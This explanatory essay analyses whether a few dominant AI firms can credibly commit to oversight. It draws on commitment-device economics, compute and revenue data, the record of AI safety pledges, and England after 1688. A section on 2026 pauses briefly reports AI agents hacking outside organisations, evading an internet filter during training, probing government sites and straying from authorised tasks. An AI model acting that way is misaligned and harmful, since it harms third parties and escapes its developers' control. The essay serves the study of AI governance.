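# Can a few dominant AI firms be bound by oversight? Commitment problems and commitment devices

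## What is a commitment problem, and why do a few AI firms pose one?

A commitment problem arises when a party would gain from making a promise but will later gain from breaking it, so others have reason to doubt it. Economists and political scientists use the idea to explain wage bargaining, monetary policy and the limits that rulers accept on their own power. It is relevant to AI because a few companies hold most of the computing power behind the most capable models.

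These companies can promise to accept oversight. A company might agree to let outside inspectors examine its models, or to stop work on a model that shows signs of danger. Such a promise requires little of the company at first. Any sacrifice comes later, after the company has already benefited from being trusted.

### The idea in economics

The economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) argues that a negotiator can gain strength by giving up freedom of choice. Schelling imagined a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 and who wants to pay no more than $16,000. Announcing that limit would not persuade the seller, who knows the buyer would pay more. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $16,001 for the house would then cost him $21,001 in total, more than it is worth to him, so the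 seller can believe he won't go above $16,000.

The bet is a commitment device, an arrangement made in advance that gives someone more to lose by breaking a promise or removes their power to break it. It creates a credible commitment, which is a promise others can believe because keeping it will still be the promiser's best or only choice when the time comes.

The house buyer binds himself at the seller's expense, but binding oneself can also benefit both sides of a deal. Schelling pointed out that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow or sign contracts, because its partners would have nothing to rely on if it broke its promises.

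Twenty years later, Kydland and Prescott (1977) found the same problem in government policy in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. Suppose it is best for society if nobody builds on a flood plain. The government says it will not pay for dams and levees there. But everyone can see that once houses stand on the plain, the government will prefer protecting them to letting them flood. So people build there, and the government pays for the dams and levees.

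Their explanation uses two periods. A policy for the second period affects people when it is introduced, but also earlier, because people in the first period act on what they expect. A government that plans in advance counts both effects, while one that decides in the second period counts only the later effect, since it can't change what people have already built. The two decisions are the same only if expectations don't affect earlier behaviour, or if that behaviour doesn't affect welfare. Otherwise, making the best choice at each moment gives a worse overall result than following a fixed rule, in this case a law against building on the plain.

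Kydland and Prescott stressed that the problem arises even when a policymaker weighs the whole future correctly. An AI company can therefore have a commitment problem without acting in bad faith. Sincere managers who judge every situation carefully as it comes can still be unable to make a credible promise when they want to.

### A promise to pause

An example with invented numbers shows how the problem works. A company considers promising to pause development if a particular danger sign appears in its models. If the promise is believed, the company gains 30 through easier dealings with regulators, customers and recruits. The sign has a 10% chance of appearing, and pausing would then cost the company 100.

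Signing looks worthwhile because the expected cost is 10% of 100, or 10, and the benefit is 30, leaving an expected gain of 20. If the sign then appears, the company must choose between pausing, at a cost of 100, and breaking its word. It has already received the 30 and keeps it either way, so it will pause only if breaking its word would cost at least 100.

Outsiders can do this sum on the day of the promise. If they know the numbers, the result depends on the cost of a breach:

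| Cost of breaking the promise | What the company does when the sign appears | Do others believe the promise? | Company's expected result from signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Carries on | No | 0 |
| 60 | Carries on and pays 60 | No | −6 |
| 100 or more | Pauses | Yes | +20 |

The company itself does best with the heavy penalty. Only that penalty earns it the 30, and it never pays the penalty because it keeps the promise. A half-strength penalty is worse for the company than none, because it creates no trust and the company still loses something when the sign appears.

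Let V be the value of being believed, p the chance of the sign, C the cost of pausing and B the cost of a breach. Making the promise pays when V is greater than p × C, and keeping it pays when B is at least C. If V is 30 and p is 10%, the company would make the promise at any pausing cost below 300. But C may grow after the promise is made. If the penalty is fixed at 100 today and pausing costs 250 when the sign appears, the penalty is too small to make keeping the promise worthwhile, even though the company would still have made the promise had it expected that cost.

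The penalty needed also depends on how likely outsiders are to notice a breach. If they would notice only half of all breaches, the penalty has to be 200 to deter as much as a penalty of 100 would if they noticed every one.

Schelling noticed a further weakness in his own example of the bet. Whoever can collect a penalty can also agree to waive it. Suppose the AI company must pay 150 to a charity if it breaks its promise. When the sign appears, the company would rather pause than pay 150, so the charity stands to receive nothing. The charity would then be better off accepting 20 to release the company, and the company would be far better off paying 20 than pausing, so a breach would really cost it 20 instead of 150. Schelling proposed spreading the bet over so many people that buying them all out becomes impractical, or placing it with an institution whose business depends on never renegotiating.

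### Four tests of binding oversight

Binding oversight is supervision that a firm cannot end, rewrite or ignore on its own without a cost larger than the gain. Four questions help to establish whether an arrangement meets that standard:

- Who can change the rule?
- Who can see a breach?
- Who can punish it?
- What does it cost to leave the arrangement?

A company might publish a safety policy in which it promises to pause if its models become dangerous, but keep the right to revise the text.

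The company can change the rule, and its board or executives could raise the danger threshold the same day the warning sign appears. Schelling used the word "promise" to mean a commitment to the other party in a bargain. Here the company needs no other party's consent, so it can release itself from the commitment.

Employees may see a breach, but outsiders see mainly what the company chooses to publish. Schelling gave the example of a country that agrees to stimulate exports "as much as possible", where nobody can tell whether it has complied. Such agreements have to depend on something observable, even if it only roughly measures what the parties care about. A policy that names a test and a score is therefore stronger than one that refers to serious risk, provided someone outside the company runs the test.

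A firm that broke its promise would be punished mostly through its reputation. Customers might leave and staff might resign. That threat has some force, and Schelling thought that pledging one's reputation was a potent means of commitment and sometimes the only one available. But he thought it worked only if both the promise and the outcome became public.

A company can easily escape its own policy by rewriting it, because it then complies fully with the new version. Schelling observed that a party that wants to back down needs an excuse, preferably a reinterpretation of its original commitment. The company can usually find one in new evidence or a rival's behaviour. If revising the policy would lose the company 15 in goodwill and a pause would set it back 100, the company is better off revising.

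So the policy fails as binding oversight, mainly because the company can change it alone and would lose little by abandoning it. It may still guide staff and give critics a text to quote, and a company may honour it out of conviction. There is also a reasonable case for keeping such a policy flexible, because nobody knows exactly which danger signs will matter in two years, and a rule that nobody can alter may lock in a mistake. But that doesn't seem to me to justify unlimited discretion, since an arrangement can allow revisions and still require someone other than the company to approve them.

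### Who the dominant firms are

Three kinds of company are involved, and some companies belong to more than one. Frontier developers train AI models at or near the highest current capability. Cloud owners hold the data centres and rent out the capacity or use it themselves. Nvidia designs and sells most of the chips that the cloud owners do not design themselves.

A few companies own most of the world's AI computing power ("compute"). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

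Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented compute under the cloud company that provides it, so OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear there. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) instead covers the compute that developers use, combining disclosures about electrical power with financial filings and outside analysts' estimates. It measures compute in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

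| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main source of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rented, chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rented, chiefly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Parent company, with some rented |
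| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Mostly its own |

The intervals are wide, particularly for Google and Meta, which do not disclose how they divide their chips between AI research, advertising systems and other work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that the five developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, and that OpenAI uses 10% to 15%.

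The cloud owners' spending is easier to establish because they are listed companies. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects their guidance as of October 2026. Amazon expects capital spending of $220 billion for the year, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion, for a total of $720–740 billion. These figures cover all capital spending, although most of the recent money has gone on chips and server sites.

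Revenue figures need more care. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* reports revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times the figure for the same half of 2025. US rules require audited annual accounts in such a filing but allow unaudited half-year ones, so the $16.3 billion should be treated as unaudited. "Run rates" need even more caution because they project a full year's revenue from a recent month or quarter. Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and noted that recent revenue data for OpenAI were harder to find.

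For comparison, Amazon's cloud division brought in $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting. This figure is also unaudited, and it includes a great deal of ordinary cloud business.

Nvidia depends on the cloud owners it sells to. Its top four or five customers made up about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to company disclosures that Epoch AI collected. Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips, so Nvidia is dominant but not the only supplier.

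### Rents, and whether they will last

In economics, rent is income above what is needed to keep a resource in use. If a chip's owner would keep running it for $2 an hour and customers pay $2.60, the extra 60 cents is rent. In AI, rents can come from scarce compute or from models that rivals find hard to copy. These rents are a large part of what a company gives up when it pauses, so bigger rents mean a bigger C in the example above.

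The evidence for rents on compute is fairly good, at least for now. Epoch AI reported that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, as OpenAI and Anthropic competed for capacity. There is downward pressure on prices over the longer run, because AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year and companies are building more data centres. The current shortage may be over within three years.

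It is less clear that the model developers are earning much. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, about 55 cents of every dollar of revenue, and Financial Express put its operating margin at roughly −4%, or 10% on the company's adjusted measure. Its net loss of $80.7 billion was mostly an accounting charge caused by a rise in its valuation. A good share of what customers pay therefore goes to cloud owners and chip makers. The developers could still be earning rents, because a company that spends its surplus on training the next model will report a thin margin even if it earns well on the current one.

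Competition could shrink the developers' rents further. In May 2026, Epoch AI described open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as "not too far behind in quality", and demand for them may have been surging. Customers with a decent free alternative will not pay a large premium for long. The leading firms' positions have also changed quickly. Anthropic had much less compute than OpenAI in 2025 but has been catching up in revenue and funding, while xAI built a giant data centre for its own models and then rented all of it to Anthropic.

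Epoch AI, by contrast, saw the market consolidating around OpenAI and Anthropic. In its deliberately simple illustration, the two start with 20% of world compute and grow a third faster than everyone else, which would double their share in two and a half years and bring it to about 80% within five. I would not put much weight on that as a forecast, and Epoch AI itself doubted that such growth could continue without dramatic economic change.

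Competition probably would not solve the commitment problem, even if it removed the rents. A company with thin margins has less profit to lose from a pause, but it also has less money to survive one. Fixed obligations make a pause even harder to survive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing as showing compute commitments of roughly $800 billion against $131 billion on hand. A company in that position has to keep growing to pay its bills, so a long interruption would be expensive whether or not the company earns any rent.

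### Why small numbers cut both ways

The developers in the table, the large cloud owners and Nvidia come to nine companies, counting Google and Meta once each. This small number makes an overseer's job easier, because the companies can all meet together and inspectors know where to go. Writing and monitoring rules for thousands of small laboratories would be much harder.

Having only a few firms may also make a promise to pause easier to keep. Much of what a firm loses by pausing comes from rivals who carry on and take its customers. If that accounts for 60 of the 100 in the example, each leading developer would lose only 40 if they all paused together, and a penalty of 40 would be enough to hold them to it. Anthropic appears to reason this way. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company will admit embedded evaluators (outside assessors with continuing access inside the firm) on its own, but will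 slow development only if the rest of the industry does.

Each of the nine companies is hard to coerce. A law gives an overseer formal, or de jure, power, but the companies have de facto power from their money, their organisation and other people's dependence on them. Epoch AI expected total AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, about 3% of US GDP. A government that shut down a leading developer might disrupt thousands of businesses and put some of that investment at risk. With so few companies, one company abandoning its commitments also does more damage, because the others lose much of their reason to hold back.

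This gives the overseer a commitment problem of its own. Schelling noted that a threat to do something mutually harmful is hard to believe, because carrying it out serves no purpose once the other side has defied the threat. Suppose a government would lose 200 by suspending a company's operations and gain 120 from showing that it meant what it said. It will let the breach pass, and the company can work this out in advance. The B in the company's calculation would therefore be close to zero, even if the penalty written into the law were enormous.

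## How well have AI firms kept their own promises?

If a government's threats are hard to believe, an AI company's reputation may be the main thing that holds it to its word. Companies have now made enough public safety promises to give some evidence of how well this works. The most useful cases are those where keeping the promise hurt the company's business. When a company keeps a promise to publish a document it was going to publish anyway, that is little evidence of whether it would accept a pause that hurt its business.

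### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, accepted eight voluntary commitments on AI at the request of the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The commitments carried no penalties, and the White House set up no system for checking compliance.

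In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the White House's wording, and scored all 16 companies on each one. A company earned a point only if it had itself published enough evidence by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item independently. They agreed on 76% of the items, and the whole team settled the rest.

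| Company | Share of the 30 indicators satisfied |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon | 67% |
| Meta | 67% |
| Nvidia | 50% |
| Apple | 13% |

The other eight companies scored between 37% and 53%, and the average for all 16 was 53%. Scores also varied a great deal by type of promise:

| Promise | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-made images and sound | 92% | Some companies scored full marks because they make no such models. The average was 84% among the eight that do. |
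| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero. |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks. |

The study's results section gives 23% for model weights, but the individual scores it reports work out at the 17% in its abstract.

Fewer companies met the more demanding parts of their promises, and this pattern is clearest for information sharing. All 16 companies had joined an information-sharing forum, because all belonged to a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute. Seven belonged to a forum that demonstrably shared information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to share non-public information with the government, and their agreements let the institute examine their models directly. Every company also described what its model could do, which helps to advertise it, but only OpenAI and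 Anthropic showed that they had tested for every kind of risk the commitment listed.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company may score low because it published little rather than because it broke a promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company may have good reason to keep its security arrangements private. The scoring could also be generous. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material.

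The scores also can't show what the companies would have done without the commitments. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, those companies were already doing some of what they promised.

The study's findings are now out of date because the companies have replaced the models it examined. The Trump administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but left the voluntary commitments in place. The companies had agreed to follow them until regulation covered the same issues, which it has begun to do. California, New York and the European Union have all adopted rules that require frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks.

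### OpenAI's 20% of compute

OpenAI made a more precise promise in the same month as the first White House commitments. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team doing this research. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

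*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Fortune, 2024) reported that the team never came close to receiving that share. About half a dozen people familiar with the team said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down requests for more chips. These sources were anonymous, but Leike wrote publicly when he resigned that his team had sometimes struggled for compute.

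This promise was hard to keep because every chip that went to the team was one OpenAI could not use for a product. It was also easy to put off because it didn't say how much compute the team should get in any one year. The company could have delivered almost nothing for three years and still claimed to be on course. Outsiders also could not see how OpenAI divided its chips.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

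Anthropic made perhaps the clearest promise of costly action. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) sorted models into "AI Safety Levels" and required stricter safeguards at each higher level. The company committed "to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to apply the safeguards. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

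Anthropic also wrote in its 2023 policy that dangerous models at other companies would not make it acceptable for its own models to be dangerous. The policy allowed looser rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being close to causing a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments.

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government's interest in such policies, called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the company's policy.

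*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traced a broader escape clause to the second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The main text of version 2.2 still required the company to pause training if its security was not ready. But a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

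Anthropic did keep its promise to apply the safeguards known as ASL-3, after a revision that made the promise easier to keep. It applied them in May 2025, mainly to stop people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. They included classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the models' answers. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to develop the classifiers, and says it put the safeguards in place "at reasonable costs". Earlier in May 2025, Anthropic had narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer covered theft of a model by sophisticated insiders. It argued that theft by the few employees capable of it would not greatly affect the risk.

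Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general pledge to pause. Anthropic now promises to delay development or deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. It defines these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

- Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will hold back until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
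- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. It will hold back until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

Neither commitment covers a close race with a careless rival, when the pressure to carry on would be greatest. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the evidence is clear or strong enough. The new version omits the company's promise to keep its finances ready for a pause. Mowshowitz's reading of its later stock market filing suggests that a long pause would now be very hard to afford.

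Competition was one of Anthropic's reasons for the change. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic also said its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial gave unclear results, and by then more powerful models were available.

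Anthropic added that governments had acted slowly and that one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research institute RAND that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

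Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals against which it will grade itself. It says these goals are not "hard commitments". Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information.

Williams and Freund objected that the old pledge had made it more damaging to Anthropic's reputation to release a model without adequate safeguards. A pause would also have been a convincing signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, whereas a report that admits high risk but defends the release would attract less attention. They worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Still, they came to view the update more favourably on balance, because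 they had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause and preferred that it be open about this.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any AI company's safety promises worthless. People also disputed what Anthropic had promised. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, acknowledged that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that impression. A critic replied that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company in this way.

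Williams and Freund are right that a promise Anthropic would not keep is misleading. But Anthropic may have benefited since 2023 from people believing the promise, and dropping it in 2026 does not undo that benefit. By its own account, the company restructured the policy before reaching the levels at which the safeguards would be very hard to provide. In the terms of the earlier example, it could collect some of the 30 and withdraw before the 100 came due.

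Withdrawing does not seem to have harmed Anthropic badly, and there is little sign that customers punished it. Its annualised revenue more than tripled in the same quarter, according to the Epoch AI figures given earlier. Revenue might have grown even faster otherwise, and the damage may appear elsewhere, such as in recruitment or in dealings with regulators.

Anthropic has continued to revise the policy. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, says the company "would strongly consider pausing" even outside the two situations, which is a statement of intent rather than a commitment. The same version clarified that a model would not cross the threshold for highly capable models if AI progress stayed at a constant rate, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. The company explained that it wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement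 by AI systems, which it has found hard to define. That difficulty is reasonable, but the two promises to delay apply only to highly capable models, so Anthropic can change when they apply by revising the definition.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies held back in 2026, sometimes while their rivals carried on. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also held off until 28 August on its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

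Anthropic disclosed in July that its own models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic (2026) said it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI announced a broader pause in September. Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, traced it to an agent that got round an internet filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, then reported that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal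 tests.

| Decision | What came before it | Position in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses part of its training (August) | Break-in at Hugging Face | Ended. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training (August) | Breaches of three organisations | The company described a pause of several weeks. It launched a new model on 22 September. |
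| OpenAI pauses training and tool use for its most capable models (September) | Agents evading an internet filter and probing government sites | OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Failures in internal tests | Unreleased. |

The easiest explanation to support is that each decision was a response to the incident or failed test that preceded it. A prior promise may also have contributed to OpenAI's restraint in August. Its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of Anthropic's policy, calls for safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" level of danger, and OpenAI had said that month that it could not rule out Astra reaching that level in hacking. Anthropic's pause is harder to credit to a promise, because the company had dropped its general pledge six months earlier.

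Fear of regulation is a plausible motive, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the incidents. Axios (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* that the US Federal Trade Commission had begun investigating AI companies before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. If the companies knew about the investigation, it could have influenced all four decisions. A Senate inquiry into the attack began in September, too late to explain what the companies did in August.

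The companies also had selfish reasons to stop. An agent that attacks other businesses exposes its maker to lawsuits and may drive away customers. If continuing after an incident would cost a company more than pausing, it will pause even without a penalty for breaking its promise. A danger that falls mainly on outsiders, and that only the company has noticed, would be a much harder test of whether it keeps its word.

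Even so, a leading company evidently can slow down on its own for a while. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in the same fortnight that Anthropic and Google announced new models, although it still had GPT-6 Astra to sell. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested it was impossible for one company to slow down without regulatory input. The pauses count against so strong a claim about competition.

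### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The cloud owners Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle did not sign. The Accord describes four layers of supervision, including internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It contains no penalty and names no enforcer. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

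The four tests from the previous section give a mixed result:

- **Who can change the rule?** Each company runs its own internal controls, and no law stops it from weakening them or abandoning the Accord.
- **Who can see a breach?** An outside auditor could see far more than Wang and colleagues could learn from public documents. This is a real improvement on the 2023 commitments, provided the auditor is independent and someone outside the company reads the findings.
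- **Who can punish it?** Nobody has a formal power to do so under the Accord. Trump could criticise a company or try to steer government business elsewhere, but he vowed on the day of the signing never to "stifle" AI, so a company might doubt that he would do anything expensive.
- **What does it cost to leave?** A company would suffer some embarrassment and might anger the president. That could matter to a firm with large federal contracts, but it depends on one person's reaction.

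The Accord therefore improves on the 2023 commitments in visibility, but not much in anything else. Trump had said he would choose someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force". It is not clear that this gives him any power to punish a signatory. The Accord was then less than a week old, so it was too soon to judge whether the companies were complying.

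### What a few cases can show

Very few of these promises have been tested when keeping them went against the company's interests. According to Fortune, OpenAI did not deliver the compute it had pledged, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before that promise could be tested at the highest safety levels. Two cases are too few to establish a general rule, and both come from the companies with the best scores on the White House commitments. Judging companies only by their broken promises would favor those that promise very little, because they will rarely be caught breaking one.

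Most of the evidence also comes from the companies themselves. The Hugging Face attack is a partial exception, because the victim disclosed it and outside researchers published their own investigation. Companies that quietly ignored their safety policies might be missing from the record, as might companies that quietly cancelled dangerous projects.

The evidence would be stronger if a company had stopped at a threshold it published in advance, before any incident and while its rivals carried on, and an outsider could confirm it. No case so far meets all these conditions. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards suggest that a public promise can get a company to do moderately expensive work, but relying on reputation alone for anything much more expensive would be unwise.

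## Why did the English Crown accept limits after 1688?

English kings in the seventeenth century also made promises that were burdensome to keep, backed by little more than their reputation, and they often broke them. This changed after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when William of Orange, leader of the Dutch Republic, invaded England and the Catholic king James II lost his throne. Parliament gave the throne to William and his wife Mary, James's Protestant daughter. Over the next two decades, Parliament gained control of taxes, borrowing and much of the government.

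In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), North and Weingast gave the best-known explanation of why these limits held. They argued that people with money began to trust the government's promises because the king could no longer change them on his own.

### Forced loans

The Stuarts came to the English throne in 1603, when people expected a king to pay for the government mostly out of his own income. Crown lands brought in about half of that income at first. But the Stuarts kept selling land to cover their shortfalls, and each sale reduced their income in later years.

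Parliament could grant taxes, but it wanted limits on royal power in return, so the kings looked for money elsewhere. James I sold the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to create only a fixed number. He then sold more than that, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220.

The kings also demanded loans under threat. In 1617 James raised almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. When the year was up, he paid the interest but refused to return the principal and forced the lenders to renew the loan. He then paid no interest for several years. The Crown cut the rate to 8% in 1624 without asking the lenders, and repaid them only in 1628. North and Weingast list four such loans between 1604 and 1625, and the Crown broke the terms of all four.

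Lenders got little help from the courts. A royal court called the Star Chamber could overturn judgments against the king. The king also paid the judges and could dismiss them, and James I and Charles I each dismissed a chief justice for ruling against the Crown.

### Why reputation failed

A king who cheats his lenders will find it harder to borrow later, which should give him a reason to repay. North and Weingast accepted that this often works, but argued that it fails when a ruler is fighting for survival, because he then cares much less about the future.

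Suppose, with invented numbers, that a king can keep 100 by defaulting, and that a good reputation with lenders is worth 10 to him in every later year. If he values each year at a fraction d of the one before, his reputation is worth 10 × d / (1 − d) today. A secure king might have a d of 0.95, so his reputation is worth 190 and he repays. A king who may lose his throne in a war is less likely to benefit in later years, so his d might be only 0.8. His reputation is then worth 40, and he defaults.

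War also increases the king's need for the 100. His reputation therefore restrains him least when he is most tempted to default, and lenders who foresee this have reason to lend cautiously even in peacetime. An AI company that expects a pause to bankrupt it faces the same calculation.

Reputation can also fail to restrain a ruler who finds a new source of money. Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun to operate in England on a larger scale and he had little to lose by ruining his old lenders.

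North and Weingast thought that reputation had some value, and that political institutions could support it by restraining a ruler in situations where reputation alone would not.

### What Parliament gained and what the Crown got in return

After 1688 the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan. Parliament also set aside a new tax to pay the interest on each new long-term loan. In 1694 a group of lenders to the government formed the Bank of England, which managed the government's loan accounts and could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent. If the government had stopped paying the Bank, it would have crippled the institution it relied on for new loans, so the government could no longer easily cheat one group of lenders and borrow from another.

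The four tests of binding oversight show how much had changed:

| Question | Under the Stuarts | After 1688 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could change the rule? | The king, often alone | The king and Parliament together |
| Who could see a breach? | Lenders noticed missed payments, but Parliament had little view of spending | Parliament could audit spending |
| Who could punish it? | Judges could rule against the king, but he could dismiss them | Parliament could withhold taxes, and the king could not dismiss judges at will |
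| What did it cost to break the arrangement? | Worse access to loans | Lost tax revenue, and possibly the throne |

North and Weingast called the new arrangement self-enforcing, meaning that each major party had reason to keep to it without an outside enforcer. The Crown had reason to fear removal, since its opponents had dethroned Charles I and James II. It also gained a great deal by cooperating. Parliament agreed to provide enough tax revenue to run the government, which removed much of the Crown's motive for seizing money. William could now fight the major war against France that he badly wanted.

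### Why Parliament did not become the new abuser

Parliament's motives were no better than the king's, and it could have used its new power to cheat lenders itself. North and Weingast gave several reasons why it didn't.

Parliament could not spend money alone, because the Crown had to propose an expense before the House of Commons could grant it and the House of Lords approve it. Independent courts protected private rights. Parliament also lacked the officials to enforce wide control over the economy, since the Crown's old administrative machinery disappeared in 1641 and many groups would have opposed building a new one. The Whigs, who led the ruling coalition, drew support from merchants and other wealthy people who wanted the government to leave their business alone.

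These protections worked best for people with property. Most people had no vote, even after the franchise was first extended in the nineteenth century, and could not count on members of Parliament to defend them. The balance between Crown and Parliament was also temporary. North and Weingast thought it lasted well over sixty years, until the Crown lost power in the later eighteenth century and could no longer restrain Parliament as effectively.

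### Debt and interest rates

North and Weingast used government borrowing as their main evidence, because lenders have to judge whether a borrower will keep its word. The table combines their spending and debt figures with the interest rate on a long-term loan from the same or a nearby year.

| Year | Government spending (£ million) | Government debt (£ million) | Interest on selected long-term loans |
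|---|---|---|---|
| 1688 | 1.8 | 1.0 | None (6–30% on small short-term loans) |
| 1695 | 6.2 | 8.4 | 8% and 14% (1694) |
| 1697 | 7.9 | 16.7 | 6.3% |
| 1710 | 9.8 | 21.4 | 6.25% (1707) |
| 1720 | 6.0 | 54.0 | 5% (1721) |
| 1730 | 5.6 | 51.4 | 3% (1731) |

Government debt rose from 2–3% of national income in 1688 to about 40% in 1697. Borrowing so much more would normally raise the interest rate, but the government's rate fell. North and Weingast inferred that lenders had come to see the government as a much safer borrower.

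### Did the Revolution make the government trustworthy?

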